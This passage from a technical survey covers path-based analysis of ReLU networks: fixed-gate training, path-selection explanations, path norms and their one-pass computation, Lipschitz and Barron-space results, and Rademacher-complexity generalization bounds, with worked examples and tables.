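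Kawaguchi counts seven assumptions in this line of work and drops five. He also points out that the spin-glass loss does not contain the training labels, so every labelling of the data gives the same loss. His own reduction keeps the labels and lets paths share inputs. The paths may also be correlated, since the average of a sum is the sum of the averages whether or not the terms are independent.

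The two assumptions Kawaguchi keeps, equal probability and independence, still turn the ReLU network into a linear one. The loss in his theorem also compares the labels with the average output over random gates. Averaging the squared error instead would add the variance of the output across random gates. This variance depends on the weights, so the theorem about linear networks would no longer apply directly. Kawaguchi's modest conclusion is still valid, that any bad local minima in a deep ReLU network must come from its nonlinearity, since deep linear networks have none.

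Some questions about training can be answered while keeping the real gates. In *Emergent weight morphologies in deep neural networks*, de Jong, Meigel and Rulands (2025) start from the same path sum and differentiate the squared error with respect to one weight. A gate is constant except where it switches, so its derivative is zero everywhere else. The gradient is then the error multiplied by a sum over the active paths through that weight. In the running example, an update computed at (1, 1) does not change the a1-to-b1 weight, because b1 is off and no active path uses that edge.

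Weights that share paths also have coupled updates. If every layer has N units, two weights that meet at a unit share N times as many paths as two weights in non-adjacent layers, and de Jong and colleagues find that their updates are coupled N times as strongly. From this they predict that small, nearly uniform starting weights will develop channels, in which strongly connected units in one layer connect mainly to strongly connected units in the next. They find such channels in networks trained on four datasets. When the starting weights vary more widely, the channels fade, as the theory predicts, but some of those networks are still accurate, so channels aren't necessary for good performance.

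### Training with fixed gates

A third option is to keep the gates dependent on the input but stop them from changing during training. The model is then linear in its path products, and the gates determine which inputs it treats as similar.

Lakshminarayanan and Singh make this precise with the neural path kernel. They call the vector of gated input values that they pair with the path products the neural path feature, and the kernel of two inputs is the inner product of their features. In a layered network without biases, it equals the ordinary inner product of the inputs times the number of paths from any one coordinate to the output that are active for both inputs. For (3, 1) and (1, 1), the ordinary inner product is 4. Each coordinate has two such paths, one through a1 and b2 and one through a2 and b2, so the kernel is 8. Lakshminarayanan and Singh prove that a very wide network with fixed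 gates and independent random starting weights learns like a kernel method that uses a constant multiple of this kernel. Similar inputs can therefore have little influence on each other if they activate different paths. This helps explain why, in their experiment with two networks, gates taken from late in training worked much better than gates from early in training.

In *The Neural Race Reduction* (2022), Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen study gated deep linear networks, in which the designer chooses in advance which parts of the network each input switches on, and training changes only the weights. This makes it possible to write equations for how each pathway develops during training, and in some cases to solve them exactly. The pathways compete to explain the data, and those that serve many examples tend to learn faster. In *Make Haste Slowly* (2025), Jarvis, Klein and colleagues apply the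 idea to ReLU networks by finding gated linear networks that learn in the same way. On tasks in which the right answer depends on a context, they found that ReLU networks tend to learn hidden units that several contexts can reuse, rather than a separate module for each context. To apply the theory, someone must first find the right gates for the task. The theory then explains how the weights develop with those gates, but explains much less about how a ReLU network arrives at them.

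Mestre and colleagues use fixed gates to save training time. Their method, GLAI (GreenLightningAI), relies on the observation that activation patterns settle before the weights do. They measure how often paths switch on or off between one pass through the data and the next, weighting each switch by the size of the input the path carries. In the training run they show, this measure levelled off sooner than the weights.

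GLAI first trains a network with half the usual number of hidden units, for 10 to 20 percent of the passes that the full network needs to converge. It then freezes the gates and gives each path its own weight, initialized to the path product. It discards the paths that contribute least on average, to keep the total number of parameters the same as in the full network. Finally, it trains the remaining path weights, which is a linear problem.

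The tests replaced a small one-hidden-layer network on top of a large, frozen pretrained model. Speed-up compares elapsed time with that of the ordinary small network, and the last column is for a linear layer with no hidden units.

| Pretrained model and data | GLAI speed-up | Ordinary network | GLAI | Linear layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-S, pet photographs | 2.54× | 88.1% | 90.8% | 90.6% |
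| RoBERTa, DBPedia text | 3.50× | 97.7% | 97.9% | 95.4% |
| EfficientNet-B0, STL-10 images | 1.05× | loss 0.00016 | loss 0.00017 | loss 0.00030 |
| GPT-2 small, WikiText-2 | 1.56× | loss 0.209 | loss 0.159 | loss 0.181 |
| MobileNetV3-S, Omniglot characters | 1.85× | 90.0% | 96.7% | 95.3% |
| XLNet, AGNews text | 0.92× | 52.5% | 48.3% | 51.7% |

The average speed-up is about 1.9, but the range is wide, and the results in the last two rows varied a lot between the three repetitions. It is hard to tell how much of the gain comes from freezing the gates, because Mestre and colleagues trained the path weights with Adam, an optimizer that adapts the step size for each weight, and the ordinary networks with plain stochastic gradient descent. The linear layer, which has no gates, also beat the ordinary network in three of the six settings, and GLAI's advantage over the linear layer fell just short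 of statistical significance in both speed and quality. The experiments did not test deeper networks. The number of paths multiplies with each hidden layer, so a deeper network would need much heavier pruning, which Mestre and colleagues list as the method's main practical limitation.

A GLAI model is still linear within each region, but it need not be continuous across borders. In an ordinary network, the contributions of the paths through a unit sum to zero when the unit switches, because their products share the same weights. GLAI's path weights can change independently, so this cancellation can fail. In the running example, raising the weight of the path x1 → a1 → b1 → y from 6 to 7 makes the output jump by 2 as the input crosses the border at (2, 1). Discarding individual paths can cause the same kind of jump.

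### Explaining a decision by some of its paths

The slopes of the current linear region are a natural local explanation of a network's decision, but they add up all the active paths, including paths that favour opposite answers. In 2024, Lim and colleagues proposed explaining a decision using only the paths that support it.

Their two-input example, mentioned earlier for its output of 3 at (1, 4), is the network

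h1 = ReLU(x2 − x1), h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 4),

k = ReLU(h1 − h2 + 2), y = k − 1,

which predicts the positive class when y is above zero. At (1, 4) all three hidden units are on, and the network computes y = 5 − 2x1. The input x2 has dropped out, because its effect through h1 is +x2 and its effect through h2 is −x2. Lim and colleagues regard the combined slope as a mixed message. They therefore keep only the part through h1, which is x2 − x1, and leave out the part through h2, which is 4 − x1 − x2.

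Their algorithm chooses paths in a large network by working backwards from the output. At each layer it multiplies every unit's value by its effect on the output through the units already chosen, and converts the results into scores that compare the target class with the others. It keeps the highest-scoring units, up to a set maximum, that score above one divided by the number of classes. In the example, h1 scores 0.95 and h2 scores 0.27. With two classes the threshold is 0.5, so only h1 passes. If the search stops before it reaches the input, the layers below contribute their full local slope. The explanation is all the paths through the chosen units.

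Choosing different units can highlight different parts of a photograph. For one image of a fox, one set of paths highlighted the eyes and another the ears. When the network classified a photograph of a mantis as a prison, the paths supporting "prison" highlighted a background that resembled bars.

Lim and colleagues tested the method by ranking pixels by importance. The insertion score measures how quickly the network's confidence in the class rises as pixels are added to a blank image, most important first, so higher is better. The deletion score tracks confidence as pixels are removed in the same order, so lower is better. The most direct comparison is with input × gradient, an older method that is equivalent to using every active path.

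| Network | Score | All active paths | Selected paths | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, ten ImageNet classes | insertion | 0.883 | 0.936 | 0.928 |
| | deletion | 0.215 | 0.179 | 0.168 |
| ResNet-18, ten ImageNet classes | insertion | 0.689 | 0.805 | 0.762 |
| | deletion | 0.180 | 0.179 | 0.172 |
| Small convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | insertion | 0.742 | 0.833 | 0.790 |
| | deletion | 0.142 | 0.239 | 0.148 |

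Selecting paths gave the best insertion score on all three networks. It never gave the best deletion score, and on CIFAR-10, a set of very small images, it did much worse than using all the paths. So selection helps find pixels that are enough to produce the network's answer, but it isn't reliably better at finding pixels that are necessary for that answer.

High scores of this kind also don't guarantee that the selected paths show how the network would respond if the input changed. In the two-input example, raising x2 would strengthen the positive answer if only the selected path counted. But at (1, 5) the output is still 3, because the omitted path exactly cancels the increase.

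## Path norms: definition, computation and comparison with layer norms

A path norm combines the sizes of all the path products, active or not, into one number for the whole network.

### The L1, L2 and mixed norms

The L1 path norm is the sum of the absolute path products. The L2 path norm is the square root of the sum of their squares. The running example has path products 6, −2, −3, −2, −3, 1, −3 and −2, so

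L1 path norm = 6 + 2 + 3 + 2 + 3 + 1 + 3 + 2 = 22,

L2 path norm = √(36 + 4 + 9 + 4 + 9 + 1 + 9 + 4) = √76 ≈ 8.7.

Bias paths count like any others, so giving b1 a bias of 2, as before, would raise the L1 path norm to 28.

For networks with several outputs, Gonon and colleagues introduced mixed path norms, which compute a path norm for each output from the paths that end there, then combine the results with a second norm. Suppose the example had a second output, b1 + b2, whose absolute path products sum to 12. Adding this to the first output's 22 gives 34, the ordinary L1 path norm of all 16 paths. Taking the larger of the two gives 22, which is more useful for limiting how far any single output can move.

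### Computing a path norm in one forward pass

A single forward pass computes the L1 path norm if every weight and bias is replaced with its absolute value and every input is set to 1. This avoids listing the paths, which is impossible for a network of practical size. In the example, the first layer then outputs 2 + 1 = 3 and 1 + 1 = 2, the second outputs 3 + 2 = 5 and 3 + 2 · 2 = 7, and the final output is 3 · 5 + 7 = 22. Squaring the weights and biases instead gives the square of the L2 path norm. The first layer then outputs 5 and 2, the second outputs 7 and 13, and the final output is 9 · 7 + 13 = 76.

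This works because non-negative weights and inputs never produce a negative sum, so every ReLU leaves its input unchanged. Since each input is 1, each path adds the absolute value of its weight product (or the square of that product) to the output. In *Path-SGD*, Neyshabur and colleagues wrote the same calculation as nested sums, and Gonon and colleagues proved that it works for networks with biases, skip connections and pooling.

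Max pooling needs a correction, because a pooling unit passes on only its largest input. Suppose the example has a pooling unit m = max(a1, a2). In the pass with absolute weights, a1 = 3 and a2 = 2, so m = 3, but the absolute products of the four paths that reach m are 2, 1, 1 and 1, which add up to 5. Gonon and colleagues therefore replace each max-pooling unit, for this pass only, with a unit that adds up its inputs. Average pooling over four values uses weights of 1/4, which must become 1/16 in the squared pass. Software often doesn't store them as weights, so squaring the stored weights would miss them.

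The same method counts paths. With every weight set to one, every path product is one, so the output is the number of paths. In the example, the first layer outputs 2 and 2, the second outputs 4 and 4, and the final output is 8. *Path-conditioned training* reports the following counts for networks that classify images of 32 × 32 pixels.

| Network | Parameters | Paths |
|---|---|---|
| Three hidden layers of 500 units | 2.0 million | 3.84 × 10¹² |
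| ResNet-18 | 11.7 million | 2.24 × 10⁵³ |
| VGG-16 | 138.4 million | 5.89 × 10⁵⁴ |
| ResNet-34 | 21.8 million | 1.19 × 10¹⁰⁰ |
| ResNet-50 | 25.6 million | 2.64 × 10¹³⁶ |

The number of paths depends far more on a network's depth than on its number of parameters. ResNet-50 is much deeper than VGG-16 and has over 10⁸¹ times as many paths, even though VGG-16 has more than five times as many parameters. Standard 32-bit floating-point arithmetic cannot represent numbers above about 3.4 × 10³⁸, so most of these path counts need higher precision.

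### The path norm as a Lipschitz bound

The L1 path norm limits how fast the output can change with the input. Take two inputs x and x′ in the same linear region. The same paths are active at both, so the bias paths cancel in the difference:

f(x) − f(x′) = Σ (path product) · (change in the path's starting coordinate), with the sum over the active paths that start at an input.

Replace every coordinate change by the largest one and every path product by its absolute value, and the sum can only grow. Including the inactive paths and the bias paths can only increase it further. The result is

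|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ (L1 path norm) · max |x(k) − x′(k)|, with the maximum over all coordinates k.

If x and x′ lie in different regions, the straight line between them crosses finitely many regions. The bound holds on each piece, and because the function is continuous, adding up the pieces gives the same bound for the whole line. Gonon and colleagues prove the version for several outputs, with a mixed path norm in place of the L1 norm.

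The bound is not tight. When no input coordinate changes by more than 1, a linear function's output can change by at most the sum of its absolute slopes. In the steepest of the example's five regions, y = −x1 − 7x2, so this sum is 8, while the path norm is 22, which is 2.75 times as large.

All eight paths are active in that region, so the excess comes entirely from products with opposite signs cancelling. The four products from x1 sum to −1 and their absolute values to 13. For x2, the sums are −7 and 9. In the region around (1, 1), inactive paths account for most of the excess. The absolute slopes there sum to 5 and the absolute products of the four active paths to 7, while the inactive paths contribute the other 15 to the path norm. Sometimes two paths can never be active together. For example, the network max(0, x) − max(0, −x) has slope 1 everywhere and a path norm of 2.

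Gonon and colleagues describe the L1 path norm as a worst case because it treats the slopes of all regions alike. They would prefer a bound based on the average slopes, with each region weighted by how often inputs fall into it. Unlike the path norm, which requires only the weights, such a bound would depend on the data.

### Comparison with products of layer norms

A more common Lipschitz bound multiplies one number per layer. Each row of a layer's weight matrix holds one unit's incoming weights, and the layer's number is the largest sum of absolute values in any row. This number limits how much the layer can amplify a change in its inputs. A ReLU never amplifies a change, so the product of these numbers is a Lipschitz bound for a layered network.

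In the example, the largest row sums are 3, 3 and 4, and their product is 36. Multiplying a1's incoming weights by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves the function unchanged. The first layer's largest row sum rises to 30, but the second's falls only to 2.1, because the weights from a2 stay the same. The product rises to 30 · 2.1 · 4 = 252, while the path norm is still 22.

The path norm can never exceed the product because the one-pass computation starts from ones and each layer multiplies the largest value by at most that layer's largest row sum. In the example, using the product amounts to setting both first-layer outputs to 3, although one of them is 2, and both second-layer outputs to 9, although they are 5 and 7.

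A suitable rescaling makes the product of layer norms equal to the path norm. Taking the hidden units in order, we divide each unit's incoming weights by the sum of their absolute values and multiply its outgoing weights by the same sum. In the example, the four sums are 3, 2, 5 and 7, the same values as in the pass with ones. After rescaling, the absolute values of each hidden unit's incoming weights sum to 1, the output weights are 15 and −7, and the product is 1 · 1 · 22 = 22.

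For a layered network without biases and with a single output, the L1 path norm equals the smallest product of the layers' largest row sums over all rescalings. Neyshabur and colleagues proved this in their 2015 paper on capacity control. The result also holds for other path norms if the same type of norm replaces the row sum. For networks with several outputs, Gonon and colleagues show that it holds for the mixed norm that takes the largest per-output value.

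The network 0 · max(0, Mx) + M · max(0, 0 · x) is an exceptional case. Its output and path norm are always zero, but its product of row sums is M². Rescaling can bring this product as close to zero as desired but never to zero. Gonon and colleagues use a similar example to argue against bounds based on the product, which multiplies the largest row sums of different layers even when no path of nonzero weights connects the corresponding units.

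In *Path-SGD*, Neyshabur and colleagues relate the path norm to a popular form of regularization that limits each unit's incoming weights separately. The corresponding measure for the whole network is the largest row sum in any layer, raised to the power of the depth, which is 4³ = 64 in the example. Its minimum over rescalings is again 22. A further rescaling reaches this minimum by giving each of the three layers the same largest row sum, about 2.8.

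A network with skip connections has no clear division into layers, and its paths have different lengths. For such networks, Gonon and colleagues multiply the row norms of the units along each path, add terms for any biases, and take the largest result over all paths. This quantity is also an upper bound on the path norm, and the two are equal after the same kind of rescaling.

### Copying and splitting units

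Reusing units does not lower a network's path norm. In the example, a1 and a2 each feed both b1 and b2. If b1 and b2 each had their own copies of a1 and a2, the network would have 14 weights instead of 10, but the same eight path products. Neyshabur and colleagues prove that, for every function a layered network can compute, the smallest path norm is attained by some network in which each hidden unit feeds only one other unit. They consider this a drawback, since much of the appeal of deep networks is that later layers can share general-purpose features.

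Splitting units into copies can shrink the L2 path norm without changing the L1 path norm. If we replace b1 and b2 with two identical copies each and halve the outgoing weights, the function and the L1 path norm stay the same, because two paths with half the product replace each original path. But the squared products add up to half as much, so the squared L2 path norm falls from 76 to 38. With enough copies, it gets arbitrarily close to zero. We can therefore infer little about a function from a small L2 path norm unless the network's width is also limited.

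### From a norm of the weights to a norm of the function

Networks that compute the same function can still have different L1 path norms. The network c·max(0, x) − c·max(0, x), with c > 0, outputs zero for every x but has a path norm of 2c. Rescaling cannot remove these paths, but a network with no hidden units computes the same function with a path norm of zero. The natural measure of a function is the smallest path norm among networks of any width that compute it.

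The smallest path norm needed to compute a function behaves like a norm. Placing a network for f beside a network for g and adding their outputs gives a network for f + g. This network has the paths of both, so the smallest path norm for f + g is at most the sum of the smallest path norms for f and g. Multiplying a function by a constant multiplies its smallest path norm by the constant's absolute value. Neyshabur and colleagues prove the general result for layered ReLU networks of any fixed depth.

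For a ReLU network with one input and one hidden layer, the path norm without bias paths is at least the total change in the function's slope. This is because a unit with incoming weight w and outgoing weight v changes the slope by v·|w| at its corner, and the path norm adds up the absolute values |v·w|. For example, the function from the start of this reference, max(0, x + 1) − 2·max(0, x), has slope 0, then 1, then −1, so its slope changes by 1 + 2 = 3 in total. Its path norm without the bias path is also 3, so no other network with one hidden layer can compute this function with a smaller path norm.

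With more inputs, *Generalization Below the Edge of Stability* (2025) uses the sum over hidden units of |v|·‖w‖, where v is the unit's outgoing weight and ‖w‖ is the Euclidean length of its incoming weight vector, without the bias. Some papers call this an L2 path norm, but it adds over hidden units without squaring, so splitting a unit does not reduce it. Rescaling every unit so that ‖w‖ = 1 turns the sum into the total absolute outgoing weight. In an infinitely wide network, a signed measure spreads this weight over all possible units. The smallest total weight that can represent a function is its *variation norm*. For a function that a finite network can compute, this equals the smallest path norm among all finite networks that compute it.

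The *Barron norm* is very similar. Li, Liu and Shi (2026), in *Shallow ReLU^s Networks in L^p-Type and Sobolev Spaces*, write a function as an average of a·max(0, w·x + b) over a probability distribution of units. Its Barron norm is the smallest possible average of

|a| · (‖w‖₁ + |b|),

where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute incoming weights. For a network of m units, each with probability 1/m, the average is exactly the L1 path norm with biases. The functions with a finite Barron norm make up the *Barron space*. Li and colleagues show that it coincides with a variation space, so known results about one carry over to the other. The term "spectral Barron space" refers to a different definition, based on a function's Fourier transform, and *On Generalized Barron Spaces for Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) treats the two spaces separately.

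### Path norms and ordinary training

In networks with one hidden layer, ordinary weight decay amounts to penalizing a path norm. A unit with incoming weights w and outgoing weight v adds ‖w‖² + v² to the sum of squared weights, which is at least 2·|v|·‖w‖. The two are equal when ‖w‖ = |v|, which can always be achieved by rescaling the weights without changing the function. The smallest sum of squares for a function is therefore twice its smallest sum of |v|·‖w‖, as Neyshabur and colleagues proved in 2015. For example, the weights (3, 2) and (6, 1) both give the function 6·max(0, x), but their sums of squares are 13 and 37. The minimum is 12, with both weights equal to √6. In deeper networks, minimizing the sum of squares corresponds to minimizing a product of the layers' Euclidean norms instead.

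Gradient descent can also limit a type of path norm without an explicit penalty. With a step size of η, it tends to settle where the curvature of the loss is at most about 2/η. *Does Sparse Connectivity Improve Generalization?* (Liang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) proves that, in networks with one hidden layer whose units each receive small patches of the input, this curvature limit bounds a weighted sum of |v|·‖w‖ over the units. Units that are active on many training patches have large weights in the sum, and units that are rarely active have small ones. A network can therefore satisfy the limit and still have a large ordinary path norm if its large path products belong to units that are almost never active.

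### Which functions have a small norm

A single ReLU unit with small weights has a small Barron norm, and so does any sum of a few such units, even when the input has thousands of coordinates. Kernel methods, which fit a weighted sum of fixed features, do much worse on such functions. Li and colleagues note that these methods perform poorly on functions that depend on only a few input coordinates.

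Every function in the Barron space is Lipschitz, with a constant no larger than its Barron norm, according to the survey of known facts in *The Barron-Lipschitz Energy Gap and Depth Separation Phenomena in Scientific Machine Learning* (2026). This carries the path norm's Lipschitz bound over to functions. The space therefore excludes √|x|, which becomes infinitely steep at zero. The gradient of a Barron function also has locally bounded variation, which extends the one-dimensional limit on the total change in slope to many dimensions.

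Sufficiently smooth functions also have a finite norm. Li and Yang (2026), in *Error bounds in Sobolev norms*, use the fact that a function on a ball in d dimensions has a finite norm if it has (d + 3)/2 square-integrable derivatives. For digit images with 784 pixels, that is about 394 derivatives. The condition is far from necessary, since a single ReLU has a corner and still has a small norm. If the derivatives are only integrable, (d + 3)/2 of them are not enough for d ≥ 2, because the function may not be Lipschitz.

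### Approximation with a limited norm

A function with a small norm is easy to approximate with few units. If d is the number of inputs, some network with one hidden layer of m ReLU units approximates a Barron function with an error of at most

C · (Barron norm) · m^(−1/2 − 3/(2d)),

where C does not depend on m or on the function. Li and colleagues derive this from earlier work on variation spaces. The error here is the largest over all inputs in a ball. *Approximation Rates of Shallow Neural Networks* (2025) extends the optimal rate to errors averaged over the inputs. The exponent is always beyond −1/2, so quadrupling the number of units at least halves the bound, however many inputs there are.

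Many functions of interest have an infinite norm, and a network can approximate them only if its own norm grows as the error shrinks. Li and Yang work out how fast. They take functions whose derivatives up to order n are bounded, and require the network to match both the function and its first derivatives. For one hidden layer of width W and norm at most K, with n below s = (d + 3)/2, the error is at most a constant times the larger of

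W^(−(n−1)/d) and K^(−(n−1)/(s−n)).

Too few units or too small a norm can therefore limit the accuracy. As n approaches s, the second exponent becomes very large, so the norm hardly needs to grow. This is expected, because functions with s derivatives have a finite norm.

For deep networks, Li and Yang prove a bound for any n ≥ 2. If the derivatives are bounded everywhere and the network is wide and deep enough, the error is at most a constant times K^(−(n−1)/(d+1)). The table shows how much the width and the norm must grow to halve each bound for five inputs.

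| Derivatives n | Width, one hidden layer | Norm, one hidden layer | Norm, deep network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | × 32 | × 4 | × 64 |
| 3 | × 5.7 | × 1.4 | × 8 |

The table gives upper bounds on the error, and the two proofs use different constructions, so it does not show that deep networks need larger norms. Li and Yang leave open whether deep networks can do better.

They use "path norm constraint" for a limit on the product of a deep network's largest row sums, with biases included and any hidden layer's factor below 1 replaced by 1. The true L1 path norm is never larger than this product, so their error bounds also hold for networks whose path norm is at most K. But the product can be much larger than the path norm, as the rescaled example with 252 and 22 shows, so a limit on the path norm alone allows many more choices of weights.

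## Generalization bounds from path norms

Limiting a network's L1 path norm limits its generalization error, because a network with a small path norm cannot fit random noise well, however wide it is. The proofs quantify this with Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a set of functions can fit random signs.

### Rademacher complexity

Take m training inputs and give each one a sign, +1 or −1, by flipping a fair coin. Then look for the function in a set F whose values agree best with the signs. The Rademacher complexity of F is the average score of the best function:

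R(F) = E[ max (1/m) · Σ ε(i) · f(x(i)) ], where the sum is over the m inputs and the maximum is over all f in F.

Here ε(i) is the sign of input x(i), and E averages over the coin flips. A set with a single function has complexity zero, because the function's agreements and disagreements with the signs cancel on average. If a set can produce every pattern of +1s and −1s on the data, its complexity is at least 1. The set containing only the constant functions 1 and −1 has complexity 0.375 on four inputs and about 0.08 on a hundred.

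The expected generalization error of a network chosen from F is at most 2c times the expected Rademacher complexity, where c limits how fast the loss can change with the network's output. We can estimate the loss on new data with a second sample of m fresh examples, each paired with a training example. The gap between the two average losses is a sum of differences, one for each pair. Swapping the two examples in a pair flips the sign of its difference, but the swap has no effect on average because both examples come from the same source. The gap therefore behaves like a sum with random signs.

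The path norm also bounds the network's Lipschitz constant, so general guarantees for Lipschitz functions apply. But Gonon and colleagues point out that these guarantees shrink only as m^(−1/D) for m examples and D inputs. For digit images with 784 pixels, halving the guarantee would take 2⁷⁸⁴ times as many examples. The bounds below shrink as 1/√m, so four times as many examples are enough to halve them.

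### Peeling off one layer at a time

The proof of Neyshabur and colleagues starts with the rescaling described earlier, which makes the absolute incoming weights of each hidden unit sum to 1 and the absolute output weights sum to the path norm. If the path norm is at most r, the output is therefore a weighted average of hidden units, some with their signs flipped, multiplied by at most r. Each hidden unit is the ReLU of another such average, taken over the layer below.

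For any given signs ε, a weighted average cannot score better than the best unit in it. Removing the output layer therefore costs a factor of r and leaves a maximum over single units:

m · R(F) ≤ r · E[ max |Σ ε(i) · h(x(i))| ], with the maximum over every hidden unit h that such a network could contain.

The number of units in the layer has dropped out, which is why the final bound does not depend on the width. The next step removes the ReLU using a contraction inequality. Since the ReLU never increases the distance between two numbers and maps zero to zero,

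E[ max |Σ ε(i) · ReLU(g(x(i)))| ] ≤ 2 · E[ max |Σ ε(i) · g(x(i))| ].

Here g, the sum that enters the unit, is a weighted average of units one layer further down, so the same two steps remove the next layer, and so on down to the inputs. A network with L layers of weights has L − 1 layers of ReLUs, so the factors of 2 multiply to 2^(L−1).

At the bottom, only the D input coordinates remain. If none of them exceeds B in absolute value, the expected maximum of |Σ ε(i) · x(i, k)| over the coordinates k is at most B · √(4m · log(2D)). The result is

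R(F) ≤ 2^(L−1) · r · B · √(4 log(2D) / m).

Neyshabur and colleagues extend this to any network without biases whose longest path has L edges, whether or not it has layers. They also show that no bound of this kind can be independent of width for the L2 path norm in deeper networks, because splitting units into copies can make that norm as small as desired.

The factor of 2 arises because a unit's output h can enter the next layer with a positive or a negative weight, and the proof covers both h and −h by adding the two cases. For an activation function with σ(−z) = −σ(z), negating a unit's incoming weights already turns h into −h, so Neyshabur and colleagues get a bound without the factor.

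A ReLU layer can add complexity. Suppose two units have the values (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1) on three training inputs. Half the first minus half the second is (0.5, −0.5, 0), which a ReLU turns into (0.5, 0, 0). With the signs (−1, −1, 1), the signed sum is zero for both original units but 0.5 in absolute value for the new one. Averaged over all signs, the largest absolute sum rises from 1.5 to 1.625. This is far less than doubling, but it rules out a layer-by-layer proof in which each layer leaves the complexity unchanged.

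### Replacing the exponential factor

Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir (2017), in *Size-Independent Sample Complexity of Neural Networks*, avoid the exponential growth by peeling inside an exponential function. For any λ > 0, Jensen's inequality gives

m · R(F) ≤ (1/λ) · log E[ max exp(λ · Σ ε(i) · f(x(i))) ].

The contraction inequality also works inside the exponential, again with a factor of 2 per layer. But these factors now multiply the expectation inside the logarithm, so L layers add only L · log 2. With the path norm as the limit, the right-hand side becomes at most

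(L · log 2 + log(2D)) / λ + λ · r² · B² · m / 2.

The first term falls as λ grows and the second rises. Choosing the best λ and dividing by m gives

R(F) ≤ r · B · √(2 (L · log 2 + log(2D)) / m).

For the digit network of Glorot and colleagues, which has four layers of weights and 784 inputs, the older bound is about 43 · rB/√m and the new one is about 4.5 · rB/√m. With 50 layers, the factors would be about 3 × 10¹⁵ and 9.2. Golowich and colleagues explain that replacing the exponential with a faster-growing function to weaken the dependence on depth further would make the last step fail, because that step needs a bound on the function's expected value at the input layer.

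Their theorem limits the product of the layers' largest row sums, not the path norm. In *Complexity, Statistical Risk, and Metric Entropy of Deep Nets*, Barron and Klusowski (2019) prove the path-norm version written above. They rescale the network so that the absolute values of each unit's incoming weights sum to 1, including the output unit's, and multiply the inputs by the path norm to compensate.

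For layered networks with one output, this adds no new functions, because rescaling can make the two measures equal or nearly equal. But the bound no longer depends on how the weights are scaled.

Some dependence on depth may be an artefact of the proof. Golowich and colleagues consider a chain with a single unit in each layer, which computes only functions that one ReLU could compute, so its complexity cannot grow with its length. For networks with limits on the Euclidean norms of their layers' weight matrices, they remove the explicit dependence on depth, but the resulting bound shrinks more slowly with the number of training examples m, as m^(−1/4) instead of m^(−1/2), apart from logarithmic factors.

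### Extending the bound to modern networks

Gonon and colleagues rescale the units as before. Because a network with skip connections has no layers to peel off, they peel off units instead, and because some units are not ReLUs, they sort them by type at each step. This replaces log 2 with a slightly larger constant. Max pooling needs its own contraction inequality, which also makes the constant depend on the size of the pooled groups. They treat biases as weights from an extra input that is always 1, although pooling units are not allowed to have biases.

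The table shows how the bounds developed, leaving out the common factor B/√m and numerical constants. D is the number of inputs, k the number of outputs, K the size of the largest pooled group, and P the number of kinds of max pooling. Without max pooling, K = 1 and P = 0.

| Bound | Networks covered | Limit on | Size of the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier results | one hidden layer, one output | path norm r | r · √(log D) |
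| Neyshabur and colleagues | any graph without biases, one output | path norm r | 2^L · r · √(log D) |
| Golowich and colleagues | layered, one output | product of row sums R | R · √(L + log D) |
| Barron and Klusowski | layered, one output | path norm r | r · √(L + log D) |
| Gonon and colleagues | any graph, with biases, skip connections, pooling and several outputs | path norm r | r · √(L · log((3 + 2P)K) + log(Dk)) |

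The last bound can be sharper for networks that use max pooling in only a few layers, if no skip connection crosses those layers. For ResNet-152, an image classifier with 152 layers and a single pooling layer, the sharper bound reduces the depth factor from about 24 to 13.

These bounds require a loss that changes gradually with the output, such as the cross-entropy loss used to train classifiers. The error rate doesn't qualify, because it jumps when the predicted class changes. For this case, Gonon and colleagues use the margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. For a margin γ chosen in advance, the probability of a mistake on new data is, on average, at most

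(share of training examples with a margin of γ or less) + (8BC/√m) · r/γ,

where C is the square root in the last row of the table, up to small constants, and B is at least 1. Only the ratio r/γ matters. Doubling the output weights doubles the path norm and every margin but changes no prediction, so a path norm means little for a classifier unless its margins are also known.

### Where the proofs lose tightness

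The bound of Barron and Klusowski is nearly as good as possible for the set of all networks with path norm at most r. The set contains the functions r · max(0, x1) and −r · max(0, x1). If x1 = B for every training input, these two alone have a complexity of about 0.8 · rB/√m. The bound for the digit network is less than six times this value. The dependence on r is exact, because raising the limit from 1 to r multiplies every function in the set by r. A much better bound would therefore have to use more information about the network than its path norm.

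The proofs remove each ReLU as if its unit were always on, which covers the worst case of a path that is active on every training input. In a trained network, many paths are inactive on any given input, so the bounds can be loose. Max pooling can make them K times looser for each pooling layer, because only one path in K gets through a pooling unit with K inputs, but the path norm counts all of them.

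The proofs also make no use of weight sharing. A convolutional layer might apply the same nine weights at a hundred positions in an image. The bound covers all networks with the same path norm, including those with 900 separate weights in that layer, which can fit many more patterns.

The complexity doesn't depend on the training labels, so the set has the same bound whether the labels are real or random. Any difference must come from the path norm and margins of the trained network. Strictly, r should also be fixed before seeing the data, although ordinary training imposes no such limit. As Golowich and colleagues explain, the usual solution is to prove the bound for a series of limits at once, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8, and then use the smallest one that covers the trained network, which makes the bound only slightly looser.

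### Sampling paths

A network with many weights can still be simple in the sense that a few paths can approximate it. *Global Capacity Measures for Deep ReLU Networks via Path Sampling* (Theisen, Klusowski and colleagues, 2019) builds on earlier work by Barron and Klusowski to turn this idea into a generalization bound.

Dividing each absolute path product by the path norm gives a probability distribution over paths. In the running example, the path x1 → a1 → b1 → y has probability 6/22, or about 27%. Draw M paths from this distribution, with repetition, and build a smaller network from them. Each unit's incoming weights are the shares of the sampled paths through it that arrive along each edge, with signs restored, and the whole output is multiplied by the path norm V. The new network has at most M nonzero weights per layer. For inputs between −1 and 1 and a single output, its root-mean-square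 error, averaged over the random draws as well, is at most

V · ζ · L / √M.

The factor ζ measures how evenly the paths spread over the units. It equals (1 + S)/L, where S is the sum, over all hidden units, of the square root of the probability that a random path passes through the unit. ζ is 1 if a single unit in each hidden layer carries all the paths, and it grows like the square root of the width if the paths spread evenly over many units.

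In the running example, ζ · L is about 3.8, so guaranteeing an error of at most 1 would require about 7,000 draws, even though the network has only eight paths. The guarantee is useful only for networks with vastly more paths.

To get from approximation to generalization, Theisen and colleagues count the networks that M draws can produce. Relabelling the units in a layer does not change the function, so the count is at most 8^(ML) · (eD)^M, whatever the width. These networks stand in for the whole set, and a more accurate approximation requires a larger M and so a longer list. Balancing the two gives, for classifiers with several outputs and up to logarithmic factors, a generalization error of at most

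V · ζ · L · √(L + log D) / (γ · √m),

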